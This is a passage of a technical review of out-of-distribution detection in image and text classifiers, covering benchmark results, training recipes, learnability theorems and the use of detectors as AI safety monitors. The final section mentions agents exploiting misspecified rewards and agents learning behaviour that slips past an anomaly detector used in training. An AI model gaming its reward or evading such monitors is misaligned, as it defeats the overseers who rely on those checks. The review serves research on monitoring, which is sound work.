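- **Anomalies far from everything:** They lie a long way from the normal points and from the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier grows more confident with distance from its boundary, so the MSP has an AUROC of 0%. Distance to the nearest training point has 100%.
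- **Anomalies near the boundary:** The classifier is unsure there, so the MSP reaches 100%. But a few stray normal points lie close to the anomalies, and the distance score gets only 32.5%.

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that none of the detectors is inherently better and that the OOD problem is too broad. The toy datasets support this in principle, but a method that beats the MSP on 14 of 16 pairs is still a reasonable first choice for similar data. The change in results with less training data is the more useful warning, because many users have far fewer labelled images than CIFAR contains.

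The OpenOOD benchmark provides common code, datasets and tuning rules for such comparisons. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 recent papers and found that test sets varied from paper to paper. They ran about 40 methods, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and ImageNet-200 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The table gives the AUROC for the baseline and four methods from earlier sections.

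| Normal data and anomalies | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | Rotation prediction | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.0% | 87.5% | 87.6% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.3% | 81.1% | 80.9% | 76.4% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.3% | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.1% | 91.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% | 89.0% |
| ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | 76.0% | 76.5% | 75.9% | 76.5% | – |
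| ImageNet-1K, far-OOD | 85.2% | 89.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | – |

On far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 90.7% for the MSP, 91.1% for MaxLogit, 91.2% for energy and 96.0% for outlier exposure (OE). Rotation prediction scored about 3 points higher on these images than the best post-hoc detector, which had 93.5%. For CIFAR-100, the far-OOD figures were 77.8% for the MSP, 79.8% for energy and 81.4% for OE.

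With many classes, MaxLogit outperforms the MSP mainly on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, it gains 4.3 points over the MSP on far-OOD images and less than half a point on near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-10, it scores slightly below the MSP, but the gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. KL matching, which did about as well as MaxLogit on ImageNet in the 2019 paper, reaches 79.2% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, almost 9 points below the MSP.

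In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Hongjun Wang, Sagar Vaze and Kai Han recommend MaxLogit and energy because both account for how strongly an image activates the network. Their large-scale results again show little gain on new classes, with the MSP and MaxLogit both averaging 80.7% over four tests with unfamiliar ImageNet classes and bird species. MaxLogit is better at detecting altered images of known classes, averaging 77.9% compared with the MSP's 75.5%.

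The gains of newer detectors also depend on the benchmark. ASH removes a large part of the activations in a late layer and computes the energy from the rest. It leads the post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K, with 78.2% on near-OOD and 95.7% on far-OOD images, but scores only 75.3% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images. The nearest-neighbour detector is the best post-hoc method on those CIFAR-10 images, at 90.6%, but scores 71.1% on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD images, below the MSP.

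The type of network also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH did much worse on transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNet but no better at detection overall. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of just 55.4% on near-OOD images with their ImageNet-1K ResNet, but it gave Bitterwolf and colleagues their best result with a pretrained ViT.

### Outlier exposure at a larger scale

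OE has the highest near-OOD AUROC on every benchmark where Zhang and colleagues tested it. They did not run it on ImageNet-1K because they could hardly find outliers that didn't overlap with the test anomalies, and because no method that trains on outliers had yet succeeded there.

Wang and colleagues tried OE at that scale. They first trained on CIFAR-10, with 300,000 random web images as outliers, and tested on six standard sets of anomalies. OE raised the average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6% with the MSP and from 94.4% to 98.6% with MaxLogit. It also helped on three of four open-set tests, but did slightly worse than ordinary training on the fourth, Tiny ImageNet.

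The larger tests used a ResNet-50 and outliers from either Places or YFCC15M, a large collection of web photographs. Most of the anomalies came from the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which holds back some classes of bird, car or aircraft and divides them into easy and hard sets. For ImageNet, it takes the unknown classes from ImageNet-21K. The last two rows cover altered images of known classes. ImageNet-C adds noise and blur, and ImageNet-R contains drawings and other artistic versions. All figures are AUROCs with MaxLogit as the score.

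| Test | Ordinary training | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new classes (easy / hard) | 80.3% / 75.1% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.4% / 72.6% |
| Birds, new species (easy / hard) | 88.3% / 79.3% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 75.2% / 70.3% |
| Cars, new models (easy / hard) | 94.0% / 82.2% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 71.3% |
| Aircraft, new types (easy / hard) | 90.7% / 82.6% | 88.4% / 79.2% | 74.2% / 66.6% |
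| ImageNet-C | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| Mean of the ten results | 82.7% | 79.1% | 74.0% |

(The paper prints lower overall means for OE, 78.9% and 71.5%, which don't match its individual results.)

Outlier exposure with Places improved detection of new ImageNet classes by 2.1 points on the easy half and 0.5 on the hard half. Everywhere else, outlier exposure did worse than ordinary training with both Places and YFCC15M. On new types of aircraft, the YFCC15M version scored about 16 points lower.

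Wang and colleagues argue that OE works when the auxiliary outliers resemble the test anomalies. They measured resemblance as the average distance in feature space from each anomaly to its nearest auxiliary outliers. AUROC fell as this distance grew, on both small and large datasets. They also searched the training images and auxiliary outliers together for the nearest neighbours of individual anomalies. These neighbours were outliers in the CIFAR-10 tests, but not consistently in the tests on large datasets.

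These are correlations over a handful of datasets, which also differ in other ways. A more direct test kept CIFAR-10 as the normal data and replaced the 300,000 random images with YFCC15M, and the results were no better than those of the original OE. Zhang and colleagues explain OE's strong near-OOD results on CIFAR-100 the same way.

Contaminated outliers may be another cause. If more than half of the Places images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked show an ImageNet class, a classifier trained on such images as outliers learns to be unsure about things it should recognise. Contamination can't explain the poor results on birds and aircraft, because photographs of scenes rarely show them in close-up.

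The ImageNet rows of the table also need some caution, because SSB-easy and SSB-hard are among the contaminated sets. A detector that treated every image containing a known class as normal could reach an AUROC of no more than about 73% on SSB-easy. The ordinary classifier reaches 80.3%, so part of its score probably comes from flagging images that contain a known class.

### Whether an altered image counts as normal

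In the last two rows of that table, a detector scores higher if it flags a blurry image of a dog. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test counts such images as normal, so flagging them lowers the score. No detector can do well on both kinds of test, and users have to decide which one matches their application.

Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy, a measure that avoids this choice. It counts a decision as correct if the detector accepts an image that the classifier labels correctly, or flags one that the classifier would get wrong. A blurry photo of a dog should therefore be accepted if the classifier still recognises the dog. Averaged over all thresholds, an ordinary classifier scores 0.661 with the MSP, 0.658 with MaxLogit and 0.655 with energy, so the oldest detector has a tiny lead. With OE and YFCC15M, the MSP scores 0.623.

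### How the classifier was trained

Most published comparisons use a classifier with a plain training recipe, while developers often use more elaborate ones. Mixup, for example, blends pairs of training images and their labels. When Wang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier with it, accuracy rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%, but detection got worse and the ranking of the three methods reversed. Average AUROC over the six sets of anomalies fell from 93.4% to 87.8% for the MSP, from 94.4% to 86.6% for MaxLogit and from 94.5% to 83.5% for energy.

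Some changes to training improve detection. In the OpenOOD experiments, AugMix, which trains on images altered in varied ways, raised the ASH detector's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%. That gain is larger than the difference between many competing detectors.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The eight test sets included SSB-hard, NINCO, handwritten digits and synthetic unit tests.

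Earlier studies had suggested that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting anomalies. Krumpl and colleagues found this only up to about 76% accuracy, the level reached by the standard training recipe. Below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38, and above it −0.08. They describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but −0.08 is close to zero. Most of the networks in the rising part were also trained to resist adversarial attacks, so they differ from the others in more than accuracy. It is safer to conclude that accuracy above 76% barely predicts detection performance.

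They also broke down the variation in AUROC by source. The kind of anomaly accounted for 34% of it. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, beyond what either contributed alone. Excluding the near-OOD sets, on which all the detectors struggle, raised this share to 33%. It is therefore risky to choose a detector from a leaderboard and pair it with a network from another source.

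The detectors ASH, ReAct and SCALE, which prune, clip or rescale activations, had their best or nearly their best results on the standard network. Training recipes such as Mixup compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which changes the patterns these detectors rely on. SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 networks, at 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely.

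GRAM, which compares feature statistics in many layers, was steadier and had an average rank of 6.5. But in the OpenOOD results for ImageNet-1K, GRAM scores far below the MSP, with 61.7% on near-OOD and 79.7% on far-OOD images. The digits and synthetic images that Krumpl and colleagues added may explain part of the disagreement, and so may differences in implementation.

Krumpl and colleagues advise users of a standard network to pick a detector that ranks highly on established benchmarks. For more heavily regularised networks, they suggest either using nearest-neighbour distances, GRAM or a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance, or testing detectors on the network itself. Their evidence comes mostly from one architecture, though results from a smaller experiment with vision transformers were consistent with the main findings.

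### Misclassified images and wrong labels

A detector may get a good score partly by flagging the classifier's mistakes instead of unfamiliar images. Krumpl and colleagues tested for this by comparing anomalies separately with normal images the classifier got right and with those it got wrong.

| Detector | AUROC, correctly classified images | AUROC, misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% |
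| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% |

If a benchmark leaves out the misclassified images, as the 2016 tests probably did, the MSP looks better than the nearest-neighbour detector. When all images are included and about three quarters of them are classified correctly, the MSP has an AUROC of roughly 85% and the nearest-neighbour detector has 88%. GRAM, unlike the MSP, is no better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes.

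Wrong labels in the training data affect the same comparison. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and a fifth of its training labels are random. Only 82% of the dogs are labeled "dog", so a classifier that learns these frequencies will give an ordinary dog a probability of 0.82 instead of nearly 1. This lower confidence in familiar images narrows the gap between them and anomalies.

In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) studied such label noise on small datasets. According to Krumpl and colleagues, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that detection and classification accuracy were correlated, and suggested that detectors mainly separate correctly classified images from anomalies while confusing misclassified images with anomalies. The results for the MSP fit that suggestion much better than those for GRAM. Because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues varied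 both the datasets and the networks, their study isolates the effect of accuracy less well than the comparison of 56 ResNets does.

### Checks before relying on a published score

1. **Look at the anomalies.** Go through a few hundred test images and count those that show a training class.
2. **Break down the average.** Check the results for each kind of anomaly, including near ones and blank images from a failed camera.
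3. **Match the amount of data.** Compare detectors on several datasets, with about as many training images as the application has.
4. **Change the outliers.** If a method trains on auxiliary outliers, repeat the test with outliers from another source and with anomalies that don't resemble them.
5. **Use the network that will be deployed.** Run the detector on that network, trained with its own recipe and labels, and compare it with the MSP.
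6. **Decide what counts as normal.** Keep misclassified images in the test, and settle beforehand whether the detector should accept altered images of known classes.

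## Whether a classifier can detect what it was never trained on

Better test sets and better-matched networks can fix some of a detector's failures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a more basic failure would remain, because training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. The extended version of their paper is *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

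Their example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs. If pointed ears are enough to recognise a cat, the network can ignore the animal's other features. It then confidently labels an aeroplane a cat if the tail activates the same feature, even though the aeroplane looks like neither animal. A detector built on this network can measure the network's uncertainty about the label, or how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. The user wants to know the probability that the image came from a different distribution, and neither quantity measures that.

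### Features that leave out the difference

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on images of dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The training had not required the network to represent the difference between a cat and a dog.

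Neural collapse helps explain this. Late in training, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for C classes span only C − 1 dimensions. With three classes, they span a plane, which has too few dimensions to represent most of what distinguishes one animal from another. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports an especially severe form of this collapse in networks trained on a single domain.

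Collapse can also help detection, because tight clusters leave more empty space for anomalies to fall into. *BootOOD* (2025) relies on this and trains with artificial outliers whose features are smaller than those of normal images. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) proves that, under collapse, a new class gets a uniform output on average exactly when it is out-of-distribution. But it only counts a class as out-of-distribution if its features are at right angles to those of the known classes. The proof therefore leaves out the hard case, such as a dog whose features land among those of the cats. *MahaVar* (2026) also points out that perfect collapse is rare in practice.

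To find out how much information the features of ImageNet classifiers contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and anomalies. They call it an oracle, since a real detector has no access to the anomalies. Even with the features of DINOv2's largest network, the oracle's AUROC on the ImageNet-OOD test set was more than 5 points below 100%. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries and a curved one might separate more of the images.

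Real detectors fell well short of the oracle, so they left much of the useful information unused. Li and colleagues also tested the Mahalanobis detector using only the main directions in which the features vary, choosing the number of directions that worked best for each set of anomalies. This raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made it worse on textures and on iNaturalist images. This is stronger evidence for their argument than the oracle's errors, because it shows that the best way to measure distance depends on anomalies the developer has not seen.

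*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to the argument and mostly agrees. It finds the same kind of gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on other data. It also traces one failure to a benchmark that wrongly included a training class among the anomalies. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, so a very poor score doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier lacks the information.

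### Uncertainty about the label

A network's prediction can be uncertain even for a normal image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues used human annotations to find them. The networks' predictions were much less certain for these photographs than for other normal ones. When these photographs alone served as the normal data, the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD images was only about 60%.

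A network can also assign high confidence to an anomaly. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish automobiles from trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with the same spread of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

They found a similar failure on ImageNet with images of striped textures, where the MSP, MaxLogit and energy all did little better than chance. That example is less clear-cut because some of the striped images may show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, but the broader results don't depend on it. The table gives the share of anomalies missed at a 5% false alarm rate.

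| Network | Anomalies | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| Largest DINOv2 network | ImageNet-OOD | 56.2% | 44.8% |
| Largest DINOv2 network | Textures | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Over 14 networks and three sets of anomalies, the MSP missed 66.5% on average.

The results were even worse in a test on text, where the classifier had learned from the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its detectors missed 95% to 96% of examples from SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions, while random guessing would miss 95%. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the classifier may well have labelled many of these examples correctly, in which case flagging them would not have helped.

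Li and colleagues accept that users often prefer a correct label to an alarm, for example when a scan comes from another hospital. Developers also design networks to ignore such changes. A convolutional network, for instance, responds to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in an image. The network's output is therefore a poor way to detect such changes.

### Larger models and Bayesian methods

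Larger models learn more features, and Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes. But they consider this insufficient, because the features that separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD improve very slowly with scale. Across 54 networks, the MSP's AUROC was much higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the ImageNet-OOD images also come from that collection.

Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which weights are right given limited training data. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though anomalies remain just as anomalous. It is therefore not the same as unfamiliarity, although it sounds closer to it than uncertainty about the label does. When Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, anomaly detection got worse as they added training data.

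The experiment shows that the two quantities differ, but it varied only the last layer. If complete networks were ensembled, their predictions for unfamiliar images might still differ after training on a lot of data, since the data constrain the networks mainly where there are examples.

### What outliers add

Outlier exposure changes the training data, so it could supply the missing information directly. Li and colleagues object that the classifier can still choose only among the known classes. This part of their argument is weak because the ideal output under outlier exposure reflects how likely an input is to be an outlier.

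They also object that features which reveal one kind of outlier may not reveal another, and the evidence supports this. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unseen". It classified bottles and cans as unseen but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Two classes are a small sample of outliers, but the much larger sets in the 2018 experiments had the same weakness. *AP-OOD* (2026), which trains on auxiliary text, also acknowledges that it is hard to find outliers that fully represent later anomalies.

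The case for outliers becomes clearer from Bayes' rule. The probability that an input x is anomalous rises with the ratio

p(x | anomalous) / p(x | normal)

A density model trained on normal data estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the normal data perfectly flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 85.5%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the normal data very poorly, but it then ranks larger values as stranger, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%. The second model does better only because the anomalies happen to lie on the right.

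The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class and then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a generic one. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved as the fit got worse. They also tried a modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, which did reasonably well on iNaturalist images but failed badly on textures.

Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method. It requires some stand-in for the anomalies, such as auxiliary outliers, because no method can estimate the ratio from normal data alone without assuming something about the anomalies. The fault that Li and colleagues describe is therefore not limited to classifiers.

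### One input scaled up along a line

A separate line of work proves that some classifiers become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They took an input x and multiplied it by an ever larger number α. The proof has three steps:

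1. While the same units stay active, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own formula, Vx + a.
2. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many, the line must eventually stay in one region for good.
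3. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class whose logit has the highest rate pulls further and further ahead, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that no two rows of V are identical, because two classes with identical rows could remain tied indefinitely. Under this assumption, it holds for almost every starting input.

A network with two hidden units can show the effect. Suppose that at point α on the line, one unit outputs α, the logit for "dog", and the other outputs max(0, 4 − α), the logit for "cat". The training images are cats near α = 1.

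```
  α    cat    dog    confidence in the predicted class
  1     3      1     ██████████████████     88%     cat
  2     2      2     ██████████             50%     tie
  3     1      3     ██████████████████     88%     dog
  4     0      4     ████████████████████   98%     dog  (last region)
  8     0      8     ████████████████████   99.97%  dog
```

Confidence falls at the boundary between the classes, then keeps rising as α increases. At α = 8 the network is more confident than it is about a real cat, so both its confidence and the ranking are wrong. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1,000, as ODIN does, only moves the problem to larger α, with confidence reaching 98% at α = 4,000.

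Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. Their theorem covers only differences between logits, so the conclusion holds for the softmax but not for every such technique. In the drawing, MaxLogit fails too because the "dog" logit keeps rising, but it would flag the input if every logit fell along the line. Measuring the distance between features would work in the drawing, since the hidden units move steadily away from their values for cats.

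The theorem also does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. It fits tables of measurements better, where a value entered in the wrong unit may be a thousand times too large.

### Uncertainty that stops changing

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, had medical data of that kind in mind. They scaled up one input feature and left the others alone. They proved that as the feature grows, four measures of uncertainty each settle at a fixed value: the MSP, the variance of the class probabilities between networks, the entropy of the average prediction, and the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. The theorem covers single networks, ensembles and Bayesian methods.

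Ulmer and Cinà again consider the last region the line enters. They assume that V has no zero entries there, so every logit depends on the growing feature. All the logits then go to plus or minus infinity, and the softmax stops changing, as do the four measures computed from it. In an ensemble, each network has its own regions and must meet the assumption separately.

Uncertainty can still level off at a high value, though. Suppose three networks assign 100% to "dog" and two assign 100% to "cat". Their average prediction is 60% to 40%, and an MSP threshold above 60% would flag the input. If all five assign 100% to "dog", the average is also 100% and the detector accepts the input. The theorem shows that uncertainty stops growing with distance, but whether the detector fails depends on how much the networks disagree.

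Experiments on two interlocking crescents of points are consistent with this interpretation. A single network, an ordinary ensemble and a network with dropout all had large areas of constant uncertainty beyond the data. The effect was weaker in an ensemble whose members were trained to differ from one another. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU used in many transformers.

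### Networks with provably low confidence far away

Some classifiers provably become unsure far from their training data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms that fade with distance from each training point xₗ:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ wₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Far from every training point, all the terms are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax is nearly uniform. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

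r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

A measures how much the weights of any two classes differ in total. For ten classes, with γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 2.64. Any input farther than that from all the training data gets a probability between 9% and 11% for every class.

In 2018, Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem. Their training method for such networks doesn't provide one. It resembles outlier exposure with noise images, except that each training step first searches the neighbourhood of a noise image for the point where the network is most confident, then lowers the confidence there. Networks trained without this search stayed confident close to the noise images they had trained on. Adding the search also lowered confidence on images from unrelated datasets.

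Ulmer and Cinà list several later attempts, including networks that take account of distance and the Bayesian last layer of Kristiadi and colleagues. The Bayesian last layer got worse with more data in the experiment by Li and colleagues. These findings don't conflict, because a method can correct confidence far from the training data and still fail on a dog whose features overlap with those of cats. A guarantee for distant inputs meets a minimum requirement, but most of the difficult anomalies in the benchmarks are close to the training data.

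### When detection can be learned

The theorems about ReLU networks concern one kind of model. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm that sees only normal examples could succeed. They call detection learnable if there is an algorithm whose error, as the number of examples increases, approaches the lowest possible for every pair of normal and anomalous distributions under consideration.

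If those pairs include every possible one, detection is not learnable. The reason is clearest when anomalies and normal inputs have the same distribution. Let α now be the share of inputs that are anomalous. The best rule accepts everything when α is below one half, with an error of α, and flags everything when α is above one half, with an error of 1 − α. As α goes from 0 to 1, the lowest possible error therefore rises from 0 to 50% and falls back to 0.

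An algorithm that never sees an anomaly cannot adapt to α, so it must use the same rule throughout. If that rule wrongly flags a share f of normal inputs and misses a share m of anomalies, its error is

(1 − α) · f + α · m

This error is a straight line in α. To match the best possible error at both ends, the line would have to be 0 everywhere, but no rule can have an error below 50% in the middle. Fang and colleagues show that partial overlap can cause the same conflict.

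Requiring that the two distributions never overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of rules of limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves it for any set of rules, even when the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case. Any finite sample has gaps between its points, and nothing in the sample shows whether those gaps contain anomalies or normal inputs that have not turned up yet.

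Detection becomes learnable once something limits what can be in the gaps between training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri show that it is learnable if every anomaly is more than a known distance τ from every possible normal input. The detector then accepts everything within τ of a training example and flags the rest. Suppose τ is 1 and the training values are 2 and 5. The detector accepts values from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 6, and no anomaly can be in either range. A normal value of 3.5 causes a false alarm, but such alarms become rarer as more training examples fill the gaps.

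This is a nearest-neighbour detector with τ as its threshold, so the theorem gives some support to a method that already works fairly well. The distance can be between pixels or between a network's features. With pixels, filling the gaps could take an impossible number of images, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Far fewer images may be enough with features, but training may have erased the separation that the theorem assumes, as it did for the cats and dogs.

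Garov and Chaudhuri prove learnability for non-overlapping distributions under a different assumption, that the density of either the normal data or the anomalies changes smoothly. This rules out anomalies hidden in arbitrarily thin gaps. Fang and colleagues prove that fully connected networks can learn to detect non-overlapping anomalies if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, so a detector could in principle memorise every normal image and flag all others. But there are about 10 to the power of 7,400 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so this result has little practical value.

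The 2018 "probably approximately correct" guarantee for detecting unknown insects is consistent with these impossibility results, because its algorithm also receives a sample that contains some of the anomalies.

### Ranking and the anomalies that actually occur

One reply to these objections is that detection only requires the network to be more confident about familiar inputs than unfamiliar ones. The MNIST network, for example, was far too confident about noise, but it was usually even more confident about digits. This reply addresses the complaint that confidence is too high, but not the overlap between cats and dogs, where the ranking was close to random.

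Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their impossibility theorems to AUROC, which measures ranking, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In a simple example, the only possible inputs are A and B. Normal data contain both equally often, and the anomalies are either all A or all B. A detector that ranks A as more anomalous has an AUROC of 75% if the anomalies are A and 25% if they are B. The normal data provide no basis for choosing between the two rankings.

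Nobody needs a detector for every possible anomaly. The theorems cover any anomaly their assumptions permit, including the worst case for a given algorithm, whereas a deployed system meets only some of them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between normal inputs and anomalies. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that, in practice, different situations need different algorithms and we should not expect a universal one.

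This reply refutes the claim that detection is impossible in general. It is a weaker answer to the experiments of Li and colleagues, which used ordinary photographs of dogs, textures and wildlife instead of worst cases. It also requires the user to know something about the anomalies that will occur. A manufacturer that has seen most of its defects can check whether its detector catches them, but a car will keep encountering new objects. Li and colleagues use driving as their example of a setting where no set of outliers is likely to be representative.

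## Using out-of-distribution detection as a safety monitor

A detector that misses some anomalies can still make a system safer if its alarms lead to a useful response. Hendrycks and colleagues have linked their detectors to AI safety since 2016. Their experiments mostly measure how well a score ranks inputs, but whether a detector makes a system safer also depends on which failures are dangerous and what happens after an alarm.

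### How the safety claim grew

The claim goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of research problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues. One is that a model can perform badly on unfamiliar data while remaining confident. A cleaning robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet with soap. A program that controls a power grid might overload the grid because it wrongly detects a power shortage in one region.

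Amodei and colleagues want a model to perform well on new data as often as possible, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They list anomaly detection as one of several relevant fields. Another is unsupervised risk estimation, which uses unlabelled data to estimate a model's error rate directly instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel cite that paper in their opening paragraph and call estimating when a model is wrong "of great concern to AI Safety". Their example is a diagnostic model that gives high-confidence predictions on cases it should refer to a doctor. They say such mistakes could cause serious accidents and could also keep machine learning out of medicine.

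In their 2018 outlier exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues name human intervention and "a more conservative fallback policy" as possible responses to an alarm. Their experiments did not test either response.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divide safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and put anomaly detection under monitoring. They draw on the example of organisations that run nuclear power plants or aircraft carriers, where instruments warn operators of possible hazards. They also want detectors to catch new kinds of misuse, because malicious users have a reason to avoid familiar methods that are easier to block. They acknowledge that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise.

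The most ambitious proposal for this kind of monitoring comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022). Their paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, is about existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They suggest that anomaly detection could help reveal weapons research, unexpected new abilities in a model and perhaps deception by an AI system. They say a successful detector could become a "watchdog" that identifies rogue AI systems well in advance. They present this as a goal for future research, and the outlier exposure results they cite come from ordinary images and text.

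*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) argues more generally that methods for some kinds of distribution shift can achieve specific safety goals, and that the two fields can adapt each other's methods where their definitions match. A shared definition is a good reason to try a method on a new problem, but the method still needs testing there.

### The argument in three steps

The case for a detector as a safety monitor has three steps:

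1. Dangerous failures come with unusual inputs.
2. A detector flags those inputs in time.
3. A person or a program responds safely to the flag.

Let u be the share of dangerous failures that come with unusual inputs, d the share of those that the detector flags in time, and s the share of those flags that lead to a safe response. The monitor then prevents a share u · d · s of all dangerous failures. If each share is 80%, it prevents about half of them.

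Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Halving the number of failures adds only 0.3 of a nine. Adding a full nine requires preventing 90% of failures. If prevention depends on three independent steps, for example, each must succeed about 97% of the time.

### Failures without unusual inputs

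Some dangerous failures happen on familiar inputs because the system learned the wrong objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studied agents that learn from a proxy reward, an imperfect measure of what their designers want. In several cases the agents' behaviour changed abruptly, which the paper calls a phase transition. An agent can exploit a faulty reward in an environment it knows well, so a detector that looks only for unusual inputs may miss the failure.

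The paper therefore proposes detecting anomalous policies, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It also suggests using the detector during training to discourage such policies. But training would then reward an agent for any behaviour that gets past the detector, including harmful behaviour, so the detector would have to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

Novel inputs can also be harmless. A delivery robot may never have seen a purple bicycle, but it can avoid one as easily as a black one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2021 that researchers work on sorting anomalies into nuisances and hazards. An anomaly score can't do this alone, since an unfamiliar leaf and an unfamiliar piece of metal on the road could have the same score. The system also needs an estimate of what would happen if it ignored the object.

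Hendrycks and Mazeika answer some of these objections in a risk assessment of outlier exposure. They concede that supervised learning is sometimes better at detecting dangerous behaviour, but argue that some dangers will always be unlabelled. They also argue that not every safety method has to prevent a particular failure directly. A detector can provide material for incident reports and studies of near misses, and serve as one of several layers of defence.

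This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect detector, but extra layers help much less if they fail on the same inputs. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of hazards together miss 1%, but if they miss the same hazards, they still miss 10%. Detectors based on the classifier's own output or features are especially prone to this. If the classifier confidently labels a dog as a truck, the MSP is high and the detector doesn't flag the input. OOD detectors usually depend on trained models, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that safety checks of this kind can fail silently on unfamiliar data.

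### Responding to an alarm

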